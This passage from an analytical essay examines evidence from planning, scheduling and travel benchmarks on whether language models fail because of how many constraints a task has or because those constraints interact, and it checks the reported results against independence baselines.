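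- Constraint type: a budget requires addition and a time window requires comparison, so swapping one for the other changes the skill under test.
- Wording: in the block, four names appear three times each, while in the ring, six names appear twice each. Using one sentence template and shuffling the names and the order of the rules reduces the effect of such patterns but does not remove the repetition.

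*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks, shows that the type of constraint affects performance. A model proposes a plan, learns which hidden constraints the plan violates, and tries again. Some constraints concern the world, such as "there is no iron at home". Others concern the user, such as a wish to avoid tools that generate high heat. The intermediate tier has similar numbers of each, averaging about 20 and 22 per task. When Liu and colleagues applied one type at a time, models did consistently worse with the user constraints. They suggest this is because a single preference can rule out many tools. Avoiding high heat counts as one constraint, but it excludes an iron, a hair dryer and a kettle.

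*AdaPlanBench* has three difficulty tiers, averaging about 21, 41 and 80 constraints. Liu and colleagues define the tiers by rounds of added constraints, not by graph density or any other measure of coupling, and describe the increase as a growing "constraint burden". Accuracy fell from tier to tier, which at first sight supports the count hypothesis, especially since many of the constraints are simple bans on individual objects.

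But the way the constraints were generated gives another explanation. In each round, several models propose plans, and the benchmark's software turns the tools in those plans into new constraints that the next round's plans have to work around. The harder tiers therefore rule out the solutions that a model is most likely to produce. In one task from the hardest tier, the model has to open a tight jar of pickles without rubber gloves, a jar opener, a butter knife or 16 other objects, while respecting a long list of preferences.

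Liu and colleagues also tested whether models were forgetting the constraints. They repeated every disclosed constraint in the prompt at each turn, which raised accuracy by less than 3 percentage points for three of the four models. Many plans obeyed the constraints but did not work. In one case, GPT-5 proposed to juice an orange by freezing the segments and letting them thaw on chopsticks over a glass. A shortage of good remaining options explains these failures better than forgetting the constraints does.

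### Do lines or points predict failure?

*PlanarBench* (Nikitin and Kravchenko, 2026) compared the number of connections in a task with the number of points to place. A model receives a list of connections, such as A–B and B–C, and has to draw the network with text characters without crossing lines. The benchmark has 199 connected networks with two to seven points. Nikitin and Kravchenko tested 91 configurations of models released up to December 2025 and gave each configuration one attempt per network. Correct straight-line drawings earned full marks, and some flawed ones earned half.

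The number of lines predicted the average score much better (correlation −0.85) than the number of points did (−0.47). The correlation for lines was still −0.80 after controlling for the number of points. Scores had no meaningful association with drawing size or response length, so longer output alone does not explain why drawings with more lines scored lower.

The choice of networks may explain part of the gap between the two correlations. The number of lines ranges from 1 to 12, but 170 of the 199 networks have either six or seven points. Such a narrow spread in the number of points tends to weaken its correlation with the score.

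Even if the gap is real, it does not separate the number of constraints from their interaction. Each line is a connection that the model has to draw, so counting lines also counts constraints. Nikitin and Kravchenko attribute the −0.85 to "edge count" in their abstract and to "edge density" in their conclusion, which are interchangeable when the number of points is fixed.

Nikitin and Kravchenko acknowledge that independent errors could produce the same pattern, because the independence baseline for a drawing with $m$ lines is about $p^m$. Their average scores allow a rough test of this explanation:

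| Lines | Networks | Average score | Score relative to two fewer lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 46.4% | |
| 7 | 39 | 27.1% | 0.58 |
| 9 | 35 | 8.3% | 0.31 |
| 11 | 10 | 1.6% | 0.19 |

Each additional pair of lines reduced the score by a larger factor than the last, whereas with a constant $p$ the factor would stay the same. Averaging strong and weak models together cannot explain this, because it has the opposite effect. Weak models drop out first, and the strong ones that remain lose less with each additional line.

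So lines became harder to draw as their number grew. Interaction is a plausible reason, since each line takes up space that another might need. The drawing format is also a plausible reason, since text characters allow only horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines. Nikitin and Kravchenko note that some simple networks, such as four points that all connect to one another, are hard to draw this way.

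To separate these explanations, they call for a balanced design that compares several networks with the same number of points and the same number of lines. This would hold both the count and the density fixed, as the example of six exclusions does. They suggest comparing the networks by how their lines are distributed among the points, how well connected they are and how many ways there are to lay them out.

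They also suggest cycle rank, the number of lines that would have to be removed to eliminate all loops. That comparison would not work with their current networks. In any connected network, the cycle rank equals the number of lines minus the number of points plus one, so it cannot vary once both numbers are fixed. The ring, the triangles and the block have cycle ranks of 1, 2 and 3 only because the triangles and the block leave some activities unconnected to others.

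## What happens when shared resources, time windows and exclusions are added to a schedule?

A balanced comparison needs problems that researchers can generate to order, and scheduling has a standard one: the resource-constrained project scheduling problem. A project consists of tasks with fixed durations. Some tasks must finish before others can start, and the tasks share resources with limited capacity, such as crews or machines. A schedule gives each task $i$ a start time $s_i$. If task $i$ lasts $p_i$ and has to precede task $j$, then

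$$s_j \ge s_i + p_i.$$

The resource rule applies at every moment $t$. If task $i$ uses $q_{i,r}$ units of resource $r$, whose capacity at that moment is $c_r(t)$, then

$$\sum_{i\ \text{running at}\ t} q_{i,r} \le c_r(t).$$

The first rule is a precedence link. Without deadlines, a planner can always satisfy it by starting task $j$ later, so links alone never make a schedule impossible. A capacity limit does not set the order of tasks. If two tasks need the only forklift, the planner has to choose which goes first, and the problems caused by a bad choice may appear much later in the schedule.

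### How R-ConstraintBench makes schedules harder

*R-ConstraintBench*, which Raj Jain and Marc Wetter of the data company Labelbox published in August 2025, adds these ingredients in three stages.

The first stage has only precedence links. The benchmark's software sorts tasks into two, three, four or five layers and adds links from earlier layers to later ones. Level 1 has one link and level 200 has 200. Each level has ten problems for each number of layers. Any task order that respects the links counts as a solution.

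The second stage starts from the five-layer version and adds three kinds of constraint, each with a probability of 75%. Downtime makes a resource unavailable for a while, time windows set an earliest start or a deadline, and exclusions stop two tasks from running at once. The third stage turns the same structure into a data-centre migration. Crews shut down each server rack, unrack it, transport it, install it at the new site and test it. They share one forklift and one convoy.

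A conventional solver first removed every problem that had no valid schedule. Nine models then had one attempt at each remaining problem, without tools, and a program checked their schedules against every rule. The score did not depend on how long the project would take.

It also gives more weight to higher levels. If $F(k)$ is the share of the ten problems that a model solves at level $k$, its score is

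$$\sum_{k=1}^{200} w_k F(k), \qquad w_k = \frac{2k}{200 \times 201}.$$

Levels 101 to 200 account for 75% of the weighted score. A model that solved everything up to level 100 and nothing above it would score 0.25, so a model can solve many problems and still score low. Grok 4, for example, solved 48.7% of the problems in the second and third stages, but its average weighted score for them was 0.333.

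| Model | Five-layer links only | Mixed constraints | Data-centre migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.982 | 0.183 | 0.483 |
| GPT-5 | 0.956 | 0.924 | 0.661 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.899 | 0.289 | 0.282 |
| o3 | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.214 |
| o4-mini | 0.608 | 0.259 | 0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.333 | 0.028 | 0.010 |

The results partly support Jain and Wetter's claim that the bottleneck is interaction between constraints, not graph depth. With the number of links fixed, extra layers had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate first fell below 70% at 4 links on two-layer graphs but at 39 links on five-layer graphs, so it did better on the deeper graphs. o4-mini did worse on them, first falling below 70% at 195 links with two layers and at 100 links with five.

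The evidence that interaction causes failure is less clear. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse when the constraints were mixed, but GPT-5 barely declined and o3 improved. o3's gain is unlikely to be luck, since each score covers 2,000 problems. The two sets of problems probably differ in some other way, such as the number of tasks.

### Two racks and one convoy

Constraints can interact even at the lowest level of the migration. One sample has only two racks, and both need the convoy, which is unavailable from minute 41 to 88 and from 169 to 203. Rack 1's trip takes 33 minutes and Rack 2's takes 58.

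Neither rack can be ready by minute 41, so both have to wait until minute 88. The convoy is then free for 81 minutes, which is too short for both trips (33 + 58 = 91). If Rack 1 goes first, Rack 2 cannot leave until minute 203. It arrives at 261 and takes 41 minutes to install, so the work ends at 302, two minutes after the deadline of 300. If Rack 2 goes first, all the work finishes by the deadline.

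Sending Rack 1 first breaks no rule at the time, but it leads to a dead end that a planner can see only by looking ahead to Rack 2's installation. The convoy's two downtimes, the two trip lengths and a deadline on a different task together cause the dead end.

This small problem has 26 stated constraints: 9 precedence links, 5 exclusions, 5 time limits, 2 downtimes and 5 capacities. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each solved fewer than 70% of problems at this level. On problems with precedence links alone, Claude Sonnet 4 had stayed above 70% until 39 links and GPT-4o until 18. If the other problems at this level resemble the published one, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with fewer constraints, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the count hypothesis.

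The evidence is thin because each level has only ten problems. The migration also requires a model to add durations and compare clock times, so poor arithmetic could explain some of the failures.

### How many constraints did the mixed track add?

The mixed track adds interaction by adding constraints, so the number of constraints rises too. A sample mixed prompt with 12 tasks has 94 constraints: 26 precedence links, 49 exclusions, 13 earliest starts and deadlines, 3 downtimes and 3 resource capacities. The links-only version would have only the 26 precedence links.

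The gap probably widens at higher levels. Twelve tasks form 66 pairs, and the 49 exclusions cover 74% of them, close to the 75% setting. The number of exclusions should therefore grow roughly with the square of the number of tasks. A problem with 200 links needs at least 21 tasks, because 20 tasks form only 190 pairs. At the 75% setting, 21 tasks would have about 158 exclusions.

Many of the stated constraints are redundant. In the sample prompt, the precedence links imply 28 of the 49 exclusions, since two tasks cannot overlap if one has to finish before the other starts. Eight of the 26 links are also redundant. For example, Task 4 must precede Task 10 and Task 10 must precede Task 12, so the link between Task 4 and Task 12 is unnecessary.

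According to Labelbox's *Announcing R-ConstraintBench* (2025), each level adds "one more binding constraint". The software rejects a new link if the existing ones imply it, but a later link can make an earlier one redundant, so the level overstates how much the links restrict the schedule. The prompt also states each link twice, once beside the task and once in a separate list, which lengthens the prompt without adding constraints.

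The larger number of constraints probably does not explain Grok 4's fall from 0.982 to 0.183, based on a rough calculation with the independence baseline. The scoring weights put the average problem at about 134 links, so a score of 0.982 implies that Grok 4 violated about one link in 7,400. At that error rate, a problem would need about 2,600 constraints for success to fall to 70%. On the mixed track, Grok 4 first solved fewer than seven of ten problems at level 40. Ten problems can give an unlucky result, but even a true success rate of 85% would require about 1,200 constraints, and the sample with 26 links has 94.

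More constraints of the same difficulty therefore cannot explain the fall. The new constraints are harder to satisfy either individually or together. Finding out which would require versions of the benchmark that add only downtime, only time windows or only exclusions. Jain and Wetter mention varying the mix as future work.

When a schedule has only precedence links, a computer can order the tasks in time proportional to the number of tasks and links. Adding shared resources, time windows and exclusions makes the problem NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problems grow. The difficulty comes partly from exclusions, because the planner must choose between two orders for each one. In the 12-task sample, the links leave the order undecided for 21 exclusions, which allows up to 2²¹ (about two million) combinations.

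NP-completeness describes the worst cases of a family of problems, and a particular problem may be easy. A planner that runs one task at a time satisfies every exclusion. This strategy works in the 12-task sample, but only narrowly, since Task 1 can finish at time 45 and its deadline is 47. We don't know how many of the other problems have such a simple solution, so we can't infer from the fall in scores how well models search through difficult combinations.

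### What the broken rules reveal

*R-ConstraintBench* also classifies the rules that invalid schedules broke. Precedence violations accounted for 93.7% of o3's classified failures, and downtime, time windows and exclusions together for about 5%. Exclusions were the largest category for Grok 4 (48.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (45.4%).

The figure for o3 looks like evidence against the interaction claim, since o3 handled precedence well in isolation. Most of its failures came from the migration, where each rack adds four links of its own but the level counts only the links between racks. Level 1 of the migration therefore has 9 links in the sample, compared with one on the other tracks. With dozens of racks, o3 may have lost track of the order of steps.

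However, the type of violation doesn't identify its cause. Suppose a model sends Rack 1 first in the two-rack problem. It could then meet Rack 2's deadline exactly by starting the installation at minute 259, two minutes before the convoy arrives. The checker would record a precedence violation, although the model violated precedence because the convoy's arrival time conflicted with the deadline.

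The wording of the task may have encouraged some violations. In a published example of a failed attempt, the prompt asks for the shortest possible schedule, even though the score depends only on validity. The model's schedule finished all eight tasks by time 27 by running several at once, which broke four exclusions. A valid schedule exists, but it takes until time 36. Once Task 3 is finished, the rules allow only Tasks 2 and 6 to overlap, and the deadlines force Task 7 to wait until Task 4 is done. A model that aimed only for a valid schedule would have had less reason to overlap so many tasks.

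### Does a longer list predict more failures in newer models?

All of these results come from models released by August 2025. In July 2026, Labelbox's leaderboard for the benchmark was still dated August 21, 2025. The leaderboard is titled *ConstraintBench*, but it is unrelated to the facility-location benchmark of the same name. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) is a broader test of newer models. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a total of 1,132 problems from established scheduling libraries.

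The problems cover job shops, single-mode and multi-mode projects, university timetables and nurses' shifts. In a job shop, each job is a fixed sequence of steps, and each step needs a particular machine. Single-mode projects are the resource-constrained problem described above, without deadlines. In multi-mode projects, the planner also chooses how to do each task, such as quickly with more resources or slowly with fewer, and some resources have a fixed total for the whole project.

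For 470 of the problems, Sharma and Sharma compared a plain description with a reworded one that had the same mathematical content but used themed names, varied phrasing and a different order of constraints. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule. The constraint counts are averages over all problems of each type.

| Type of problem | Average number of constraints | Plain description | Reworded description |
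|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse shifts, one week | 30 | 100% | 91% |
| Nurse rosters, four weeks | 107 | 65% | 64% |
| University timetables | 157 | 5% | 5% |
| Single-mode projects | 322 | 82% | 20% |
| Job shop | 696 | 98% | 98% |
| Multi-mode projects | 740 | 89% | 53% |

The number of constraints predicts these results poorly. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the job-shop problems, which average 696 constraints, but only one of the 21 timetables, which average 157. This may be because a timetable has a fixed number of rooms and periods, so an early choice can leave no available slot for a later course. In a job-shop problem, the planner can always postpone a step until its machine is free, and running one job at a time gives a valid schedule.

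This comparison isn't controlled, because the types differ in size, vocabulary and what counts as a constraint. The multi-mode projects average more than twice as many constraints as the single-mode ones, even though they have only 12 to 32 activities, compared with 32 to 122.

The easiest single-mode projects and the hardest multi-mode projects both have 32 activities, so we can compare them at the same size. With reworded descriptions, GPT-5.5 solved 57% of these single-mode projects and 31% of the multi-mode ones. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 46% to 15%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0% to 21%. The fixed totals in the multi-mode version are global constraints. Running one task at a time no longer guarantees a valid plan, because the planner can still choose modes that use up a shared total. But the modes also add constraints and text, so this comparison has the same weakness as the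 mixed track.

The results on single-mode projects are hard for either hypothesis to explain. Rewording the problems cut GPT-5.5's success rate from 82% to 20%, although the number of constraints and their coupling stayed the same. Like job-shop problems, these projects always have a valid schedule that runs one task at a time. One difference is that a job-shop description lists the steps of each job in sequence, even after rewording, whereas a project description scatters its precedence links over many sentences. A model has to assemble the network from those sentences before it can plan.

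Sharma and Sharma also changed one feature of the wording at a time. They counted violations per scheduled item and compared each change's effect with the variation between random versions of the same kind of rewording. Shuffling the constraints had an effect beyond this noise on five of the 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick. Paraphrasing had such an effect only on Llama 4 Maverick, and new themes had none on any model. The median effect of shuffling on GPT-5.5 was zero, but a median can miss a large effect confined to single-mode projects, which make up only 100 of the 470 problems.

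The scores probably understate what the models can do, because the models were instructed to output only the schedule, with no written reasoning, and to avoid tools. Each model ran with its default settings, so some may have reasoned internally before answering while others did not. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) uses the job-shop and project problems to test a different approach, in which the model describes the problem formally and a solver finds the schedule.

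### Three tasks and two links

The scheduling experiment that comes closest to holding the count fixed is much smaller. Ding, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TCP*, wrote 600 problems in which two people discuss a joint project and the model has to work out the earliest time or day they can finish. Every project has two people, three tasks and two precedence links. The links come in three arrangements:

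- Chain: A must precede B, and B must precede C.
- Fork: A must precede both B and C.
- Join: A and B must both precede C.

The constraint graph of the links has two of its three possible edges in each arrangement, so its density and treewidth are also the same across arrangements. The problems also include working hours, time zones, days off and breaks between tasks, which the software generates separately from the arrangement.

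Ding and colleagues tested five models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on each arrangement. All five did better on chains than on forks and joins. This is surprising if we think of constraints only as restrictions, because the chain is the most restrictive arrangement. Its two links also imply that A must precede C, which settles the order of all three pairs. A fork or a join leaves the order of one pair open, so the two people can work on those tasks at the same time.

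The extra freedom makes the question harder because the model has to find the earliest finish among more possible schedules. The choice of person also matters more. In one fork, a researcher in Australia and another on the American east coast each need three hours between tasks. The fastest plan gives each of them one of the last two tasks and finishes at 15:00 GMT. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave all three tasks to the Australian, who finished the next day, eleven hours later than in the fastest plan. The model respected the Australian's hours and breaks but divided the tasks badly.

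The arrangement of tasks and links can affect accuracy even when their numbers stay fixed. This result is weaker evidence about planning under hard constraints, because a model can find a valid schedule and still give the wrong answer if a faster one exists. Wording could also affect accuracy, since each arrangement has its own set of project stories.

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the fork when given the same facts as a bare list of rules. Wording clearly mattered across the whole benchmark too. On all 600 problems, o4-mini scored 87% on the bare versions and 81% on the conversations, the best result of any model. Some of the remaining errors had little to do with the number of constraints or their interaction. One model treated Central European Time as two hours ahead of GMT instead of one, so every later task in its schedule started too early.

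## Do travel planners fail because timing is tight or because the list of constraints is long?

Travel planning adds prices, bookings and personal preferences to the timing constraints of a scheduling problem. The most detailed evidence comes from *WorldTravel*, the benchmark of European city trips on which scores collapse at about ten constraints. It has 150 tasks, 30 each for Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, with 10 to 23 constraints per task. *WorldTravel* measures coupling by the number of "temporal anchors" (activities with a fixed entry time), which ranges from zero to five per task.

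The model can make up to 30 calls to tools that show ticket slots, opening hours, visit lengths and travel times. The tools return written descriptions in one version of the test and pictures of booking pages in the other, where the model must notice details such as a sold-out slot being grey. GPT-5.2, the best of the ten models tested, produced feasible plans for 32.67% of the tasks with text and 19.33% with pictures. The constraints were the same in both versions, so the difference comes from reading the pages. People produced feasible plans 77.86% of the time on a sample of 30 tasks. The models date from December 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

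### What the threshold of ten counts

Each task has 10 to 23 constraints, but only the hard ones affect feasibility. There are 6 to 13 of these per task, between nine and ten on average, and they concern time: when to enter, how long to stay and how early to arrive. The soft constraints cover exact prices and the choice of hotel.

The reported threshold refers to hard constraints alone. It could not refer to the total, because every task has at least ten constraints overall. The developers grouped the tasks by number of hard constraints and averaged the models' results. Models produced feasible plans for 36.3% of tasks with 6 or 7 hard constraints, 18.3% with 8 or 9, 3.4% with 10 or 11, and 3.1% with more.

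However, tasks with more hard constraints also tend to have tighter timing, as the two published examples show:

| | Vienna task | Berlin task |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed entry times | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum visit lengths | 5 | 5 |
| Early-arrival rules | 1 | 3 |
| Hard constraints | 9 | 12 |

Both days have five activities, so all three of Berlin's extra constraints are about arrival times. The threshold could therefore be caused by tighter timing as easily as by a longer list.

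The pattern of decline is also odd. Success halves from the first group to the second, falls by four fifths in the third and then barely changes. A model that was running out of capacity should keep getting worse, although there is little room to fall below 3%. The sudden drop may be due to how the developers built the tasks. They wrote a set of core scenarios and turned each into several tasks by changing details such as the travellers' ages, languages or budget. The 150 tasks are therefore not independent, and a few difficult scenarios could lower the success rate of a whole group.

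### Why GPT-5.2 beats its baseline

GPT-5.2 satisfied 78% of hard constraints on average. If its violations were independent, it would produce a feasible plan for 8% of tasks with ten hard constraints (0.78¹⁰) and for about 11% of tasks across the whole benchmark, where tasks have 6 to 13 hard constraints. It produced feasible plans for 33% of the benchmark's tasks. Even on tasks with 10 or 11 hard constraints, it succeeded 13.5% of the time, compared with the 7% or 8% expected if violations were independent.

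Its violations were therefore concentrated in fewer plans than if constraints had failed independently. Two thirds of its plans were infeasible, and these broke about a third of their hard constraints on average, or about three out of ten. People failed much less often, but their infeasible plans also broke about 29% of the hard constraints. This suggests that the clustering comes at least partly from the tasks rather than from a weakness peculiar to language models.

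The Berlin task shows how one mistake can break more than one constraint. A family has to enter the DDR Museum at 10:00, the Berlin Story Bunker at 14:00 and the cathedral at 18:30. The Bunker takes four hours and the cathedral requires visitors to arrive 15 minutes early, which leaves 15 minutes to travel from the Bunker to the cathedral. A model that allowed only two hours for the Bunker would break the rule about visit length. The family would then seem free from 16:00, so the model might also book an earlier slot at the cathedral and break a second rule.

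Uneven task difficulty could produce the same pattern without such a chain of errors. Suppose GPT-5.2 satisfied 95% of the constraints in half of the tasks and 61% in the other half, which still averages 78%. If each task had ten constraints and violations within a task were independent, it would succeed on 60% of the easier tasks and fewer than 1% of the harder ones, or 30% overall.

The results for each type of constraint show how strongly successes cluster. GPT-5.2 satisfied all the visit lengths in 75 of the 150 tasks, all the entry times in 51 and all the early-arrival rules in 113. If these results were independent, about 13% of its plans would be feasible (0.50 × 0.34 × 0.75). In fact 49 were, so almost every plan with the right entry times was also right in every other way. (This assumes that a task with no fixed entry time counts as a pass.)

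The two errors that *WorldTravel* illustrates can be explained without coupling, because each breaks a rule about a single activity. In one, the model planned a morning visit to an exhibition whose tours start at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. In the other, it allowed two hours for an in-depth visit that takes four to five. A model that checked its activities one at a time would have caught both. Finding the right entry times may still require working out the whole day, which would support the coupling hypothesis.

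The scoring may add to the clustering of failures. A program compares the entry times with those in a reference itinerary, so a plan with different but workable times would fail several checks at once. The developers tried to prevent this by blocking alternative slots, often until only the reference itinerary remained valid.

### Do more fixed entry times lower the success rate?

*WorldTravel* does not report how feasibility changes with the number of anchors. The nearest evidence is its test of whether models fail because they cannot find the facts they need. The test used the 30 tasks with five anchors, the most coupled by the paper's measure, and gave five models a structured list of all the slots, opening hours, visit lengths and travel times.

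| Model | All 150 tasks | 30 five-anchor tasks | Same 30 tasks with facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 8.7% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Average | 17.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Giving the models the facts did not help on average, so most of the difficulty in the text version lies in the planning itself. Surprisingly, the models did about as well on the five-anchor tasks, the most coupled by the developers' measure, as on the whole benchmark.

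This is hard to reconcile with the threshold. If every timed activity also has a minimum visit length, as in the two published tasks, a task with five anchors has at least ten hard constraints. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 37% of the five-anchor tasks and only 13.5% of the tasks with 10 or 11 hard constraints. The five-anchor tasks either have unusually few other constraints or are unusually easy for the number they have. It is also unclear which tasks the developers selected. The published prompt for this test covers only Berlin, which has exactly 30 tasks, but the Berlin task described above has four anchors.

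The number of anchors may also be a poor measure of coupling. If a museum has only one open slot, the planner has no choice about when to visit, whatever else is in the plan. Similarly, the budget cap of 120 in the three-item example left nothing to trade off. Entry times create more coupling when each attraction has several open slots and choosing one rules out some slots at other attractions.

In a second test, the developers shortened the list of constraints without changing the timing. They told four models to ignore prices and hotels, which removed six constraints from each of the two published tasks. In the text version, GPT-5.2's feasibility rate rose by only 0.7 percentage points, or one task in 150. Gemini 3 Pro gained 2.7 points and GPT-5.1 gained 3.3, while Doubao 1.8 Pro's rate more than doubled, from 8.7% to 18%.

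A longer list therefore seems to hurt some models, but it does not explain GPT-5.2's failures. This test has a weakness too. The developers put the new instructions in front of the original ones, including the original price rules, so the models had fewer requirements to meet but more text to read. The extra text may have hidden some of the benefit of having fewer requirements.

### Budget and scheduling errors in DeepPlanning

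*DeepPlanning* has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, covering trips of two to seven days in China. A model must write a minute-by-minute schedule and an itemised budget. The scoring program checks eight dimensions of common sense, such as whether the timing is feasible, whether attractions are open and whether the total cost is correct. It also checks whether the plan meets all of the traveller's personal requirements.

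With its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the common-sense dimensions and met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of cases, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. It is tempting to infer from such a gap that models lack a separate skill for combining requirements. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of research on AI agents, suggest that satisfying many constraints at once is a distinct capability. But a fully correct plan has to pass nine separate checks, and the independence baseline for GPT-5.2 is

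$$0.885^8 \times 0.833 \approx 0.31.$$

| Model | Common-sense dimensions passed | Plans that met all personal requirements | Independence baseline | Fully correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 11% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 65.9% | 10% | 18.9% |
| o3 | 76.5% | 55.6% | 7% | 11.3% |

All four models did better than their baselines, so the gap alone is not evidence that they lack a skill. However, interactions between constraints could still have lowered the separate scores.

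The developers also examined 80 travel plans that Claude Opus 4.5 got wrong. The most common problem, with 101 instances, was failing to fit the parts together, which includes overlapping activities, days that do not connect and repeated types of restaurant. In another 86 instances, the plan broke an unstated constraint, for example by booking four people on a flight with two seats left.

Some of the scheduling errors may have started with the number of attractions a plan had to include. When a task required more attractions, models were more likely to skip looking up the journeys between them. A plan made without journey times can easily include an impossible connection. The error would then look like a failure to resolve a conflict between two activities, even though the model never looked up the journey time that made them conflict.

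Budget errors are similarly ambiguous. The common-sense cost check tests whether the model added up the total correctly, and models also sometimes copied prices wrongly, such as writing ¥150 for a ¥100 item. Both are bookkeeping errors, like the tracking errors in *HiMAP-Travel*.

Scores also fell as trips grew from two to seven days. This comparison cannot separate the two hypotheses, because each extra day adds facts to find, activities to place and ways for those activities to conflict.

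On the same tasks, GPT-5.2's share of fully correct travel plans fell from 35.0% to 0.4% when reasoning was turned off. This drop fits both hypotheses, because reasoning lets a model revise a plan when two choices conflict and also lets it check a long list of constraints.

### Can a planner solve TravelPlanner one choice at a time?

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best known of the older benchmarks that *WorldTravel* calls solvable by local choices. It has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan for 0.6% of them, and the other models tested produced none.

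That result is now mainly of historical interest. The models also had to collect the information themselves, and some got stuck in loops or used the tools incorrectly. Even the easiest requests involve nine checks, eight for common sense and one for the budget. A model with an independent 57% chance of passing each check would pass all nine on about 0.6% of requests, so the score could be this low even if the constraints did not interact.

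Later models did much better when given all the necessary information in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *IMAGINE* that GPT-4o succeeded on 7% of tasks and DeepSeek-R1 on 40%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, first on worked solutions from a team of larger models and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This raised its success rate from 5.9% to 82.7%. The training requests followed the same pattern as the benchmark's, so the skill may not transfer to other kinds of planning. But the result shows that neither the number of constraints nor the interactions between them put these tasks beyond a small model.

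The claim about local choices is mostly right for the shortest trips. The budget is the only hard constraint that covers the whole trip. The others concern the type of room, the house rules, the cuisine and the means of transport. Suppose that choice $x_i$ costs $c_i(x_i)$ and that every rule except the budget concerns one choice at a time. Then

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n} \sum_i c_i(x_i) = \sum_i \min_{x_i} c_i(x_i).$$

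Choosing the cheapest acceptable option for each part gives the cheapest acceptable trip. Xie and colleagues set each budget from the cost of a valid plan written by a person, so at least one valid plan always fits the budget, and the cheapest one therefore does too. For a three-day trip to one city, a planner could choose the cheapest suitable room, the cheapest permitted transport and the cheapest suitable restaurants. To avoid repeating a restaurant, it would only need to pick the next cheapest one for each meal.

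Longer trips are harder to divide up in this way. Five-day trips cover two cities in a state and seven-day trips cover three, and the planner has to decide which ones. The city with the cheapest hotels may have expensive connections or none. The planner also can't mix flights with self-driving, so the choice of transport for one leg restricts the others.

Xie and colleagues tested a greedy method that chose options by price. It satisfied more of the hard constraints than the best language agent but produced no fully valid plans. The method ignored rules that a planner could have checked one option at a time, such as a hotel's minimum stay, so its failure does not refute the claim about local choices.

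A model can fail because of coupling even where a greedy method works. If it chooses hotels and meals for their appeal without checking the total against the budget, it will often overspend, just as the office manager who chose slots separately usually double-booked the only meeting room.

Discounts can make even careful greedy choices fail. In *DeepPlanning*'s shopping tasks, a basket with a higher list price can cost less after coupons. Suppose a shopper needs an item that costs 90 and another that costs either 100 or 115, and a coupon takes 50 off any order of at least 200. The cheaper pair costs 190 and doesn't qualify for the coupon. The more expensive pair costs 205, or 155 after the discount. Models did worse as the developers added price limits and coupons to these tasks, but these additions also made the list of requirements longer.

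### The same constraints in a different order

*FLEX-TRAVELPLANNER* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) varied when a model learned about each constraint but kept the final set the same. It used 120 requests from TravelPlanner, each with a budget and one to three local constraints, such as a type of room or cuisine. In one version, the model received everything at once. In others, the model wrote a plan first and revised it when one or two more constraints arrived. The table compares the one-turn and two-turn versions.

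| When the budget arrived | GPT-4o plans within budget | Llama 3.1 70B plans within budget |
|---|---|---|
| With all the other constraints | 52% | 44% |
| In the first turn, before a local constraint | 47% | 45% |
| In the second turn, after the local constraints | 63% | 67% |

The number of constraints cannot explain these differences, because each request ended with the same constraints and the same set of valid plans. A simple tendency to favour the latest instruction cannot explain them either. It would have raised the pass rates for local constraints when one of them came last, but those rates stayed at 62% or 63% in both two-turn orders.

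The difference in scope is a better explanation. A model can satisfy a rule about the hotel by changing the hotel, but that change can put the plan over budget because the budget depends on every purchase. When Oh and colleagues added a local constraint after the budget, more plans went over budget than came back within it in all four comparisons. The widest margin was 47 plans to 7, and the narrowest was 25 to 21.

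A late budget may also help for a reason largely unrelated to coupling, because the model already has a complete plan and only has to reduce its total cost. With the full list in one turn, it has to write the plan and control its cost at the same time. The advantage of a late budget was smaller in the three-turn version (8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 4 for Llama) than in the two-turn version (16 and 22).

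Oh and colleagues also tested 134 requests in which a new preference conflicted with the budget. For example, a traveller might ask to eat a certain cuisine several times "if possible" on a budget too low to allow it. The right response was to drop the preference, but GPT-4o broke the budget to satisfy it in 59% of cases, and Llama in 62%. Some of the overspending in the main experiment may therefore come from prioritising the wrong requirement, even when the model recognises the conflict. Both models date from 2024 and lack the extended reasoning that made a large difference in *DeepPlanning*, so the order may matter less to current models.

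## Do models fail where constraints are most numerous or where solutions are hardest to find?

When researchers add constraints to a travel or scheduling task, they usually add new kinds of constraint as well. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) puzzles avoid this problem because every decision is a choice between true and false, and every constraint can have the same form. As constraints are added, random SAT puzzles become harder for a conventional solver up to a point, then easier again. We can therefore check whether language models fail on the puzzles with the most constraints or on those that are hardest to solve.

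### Two diners and a menu

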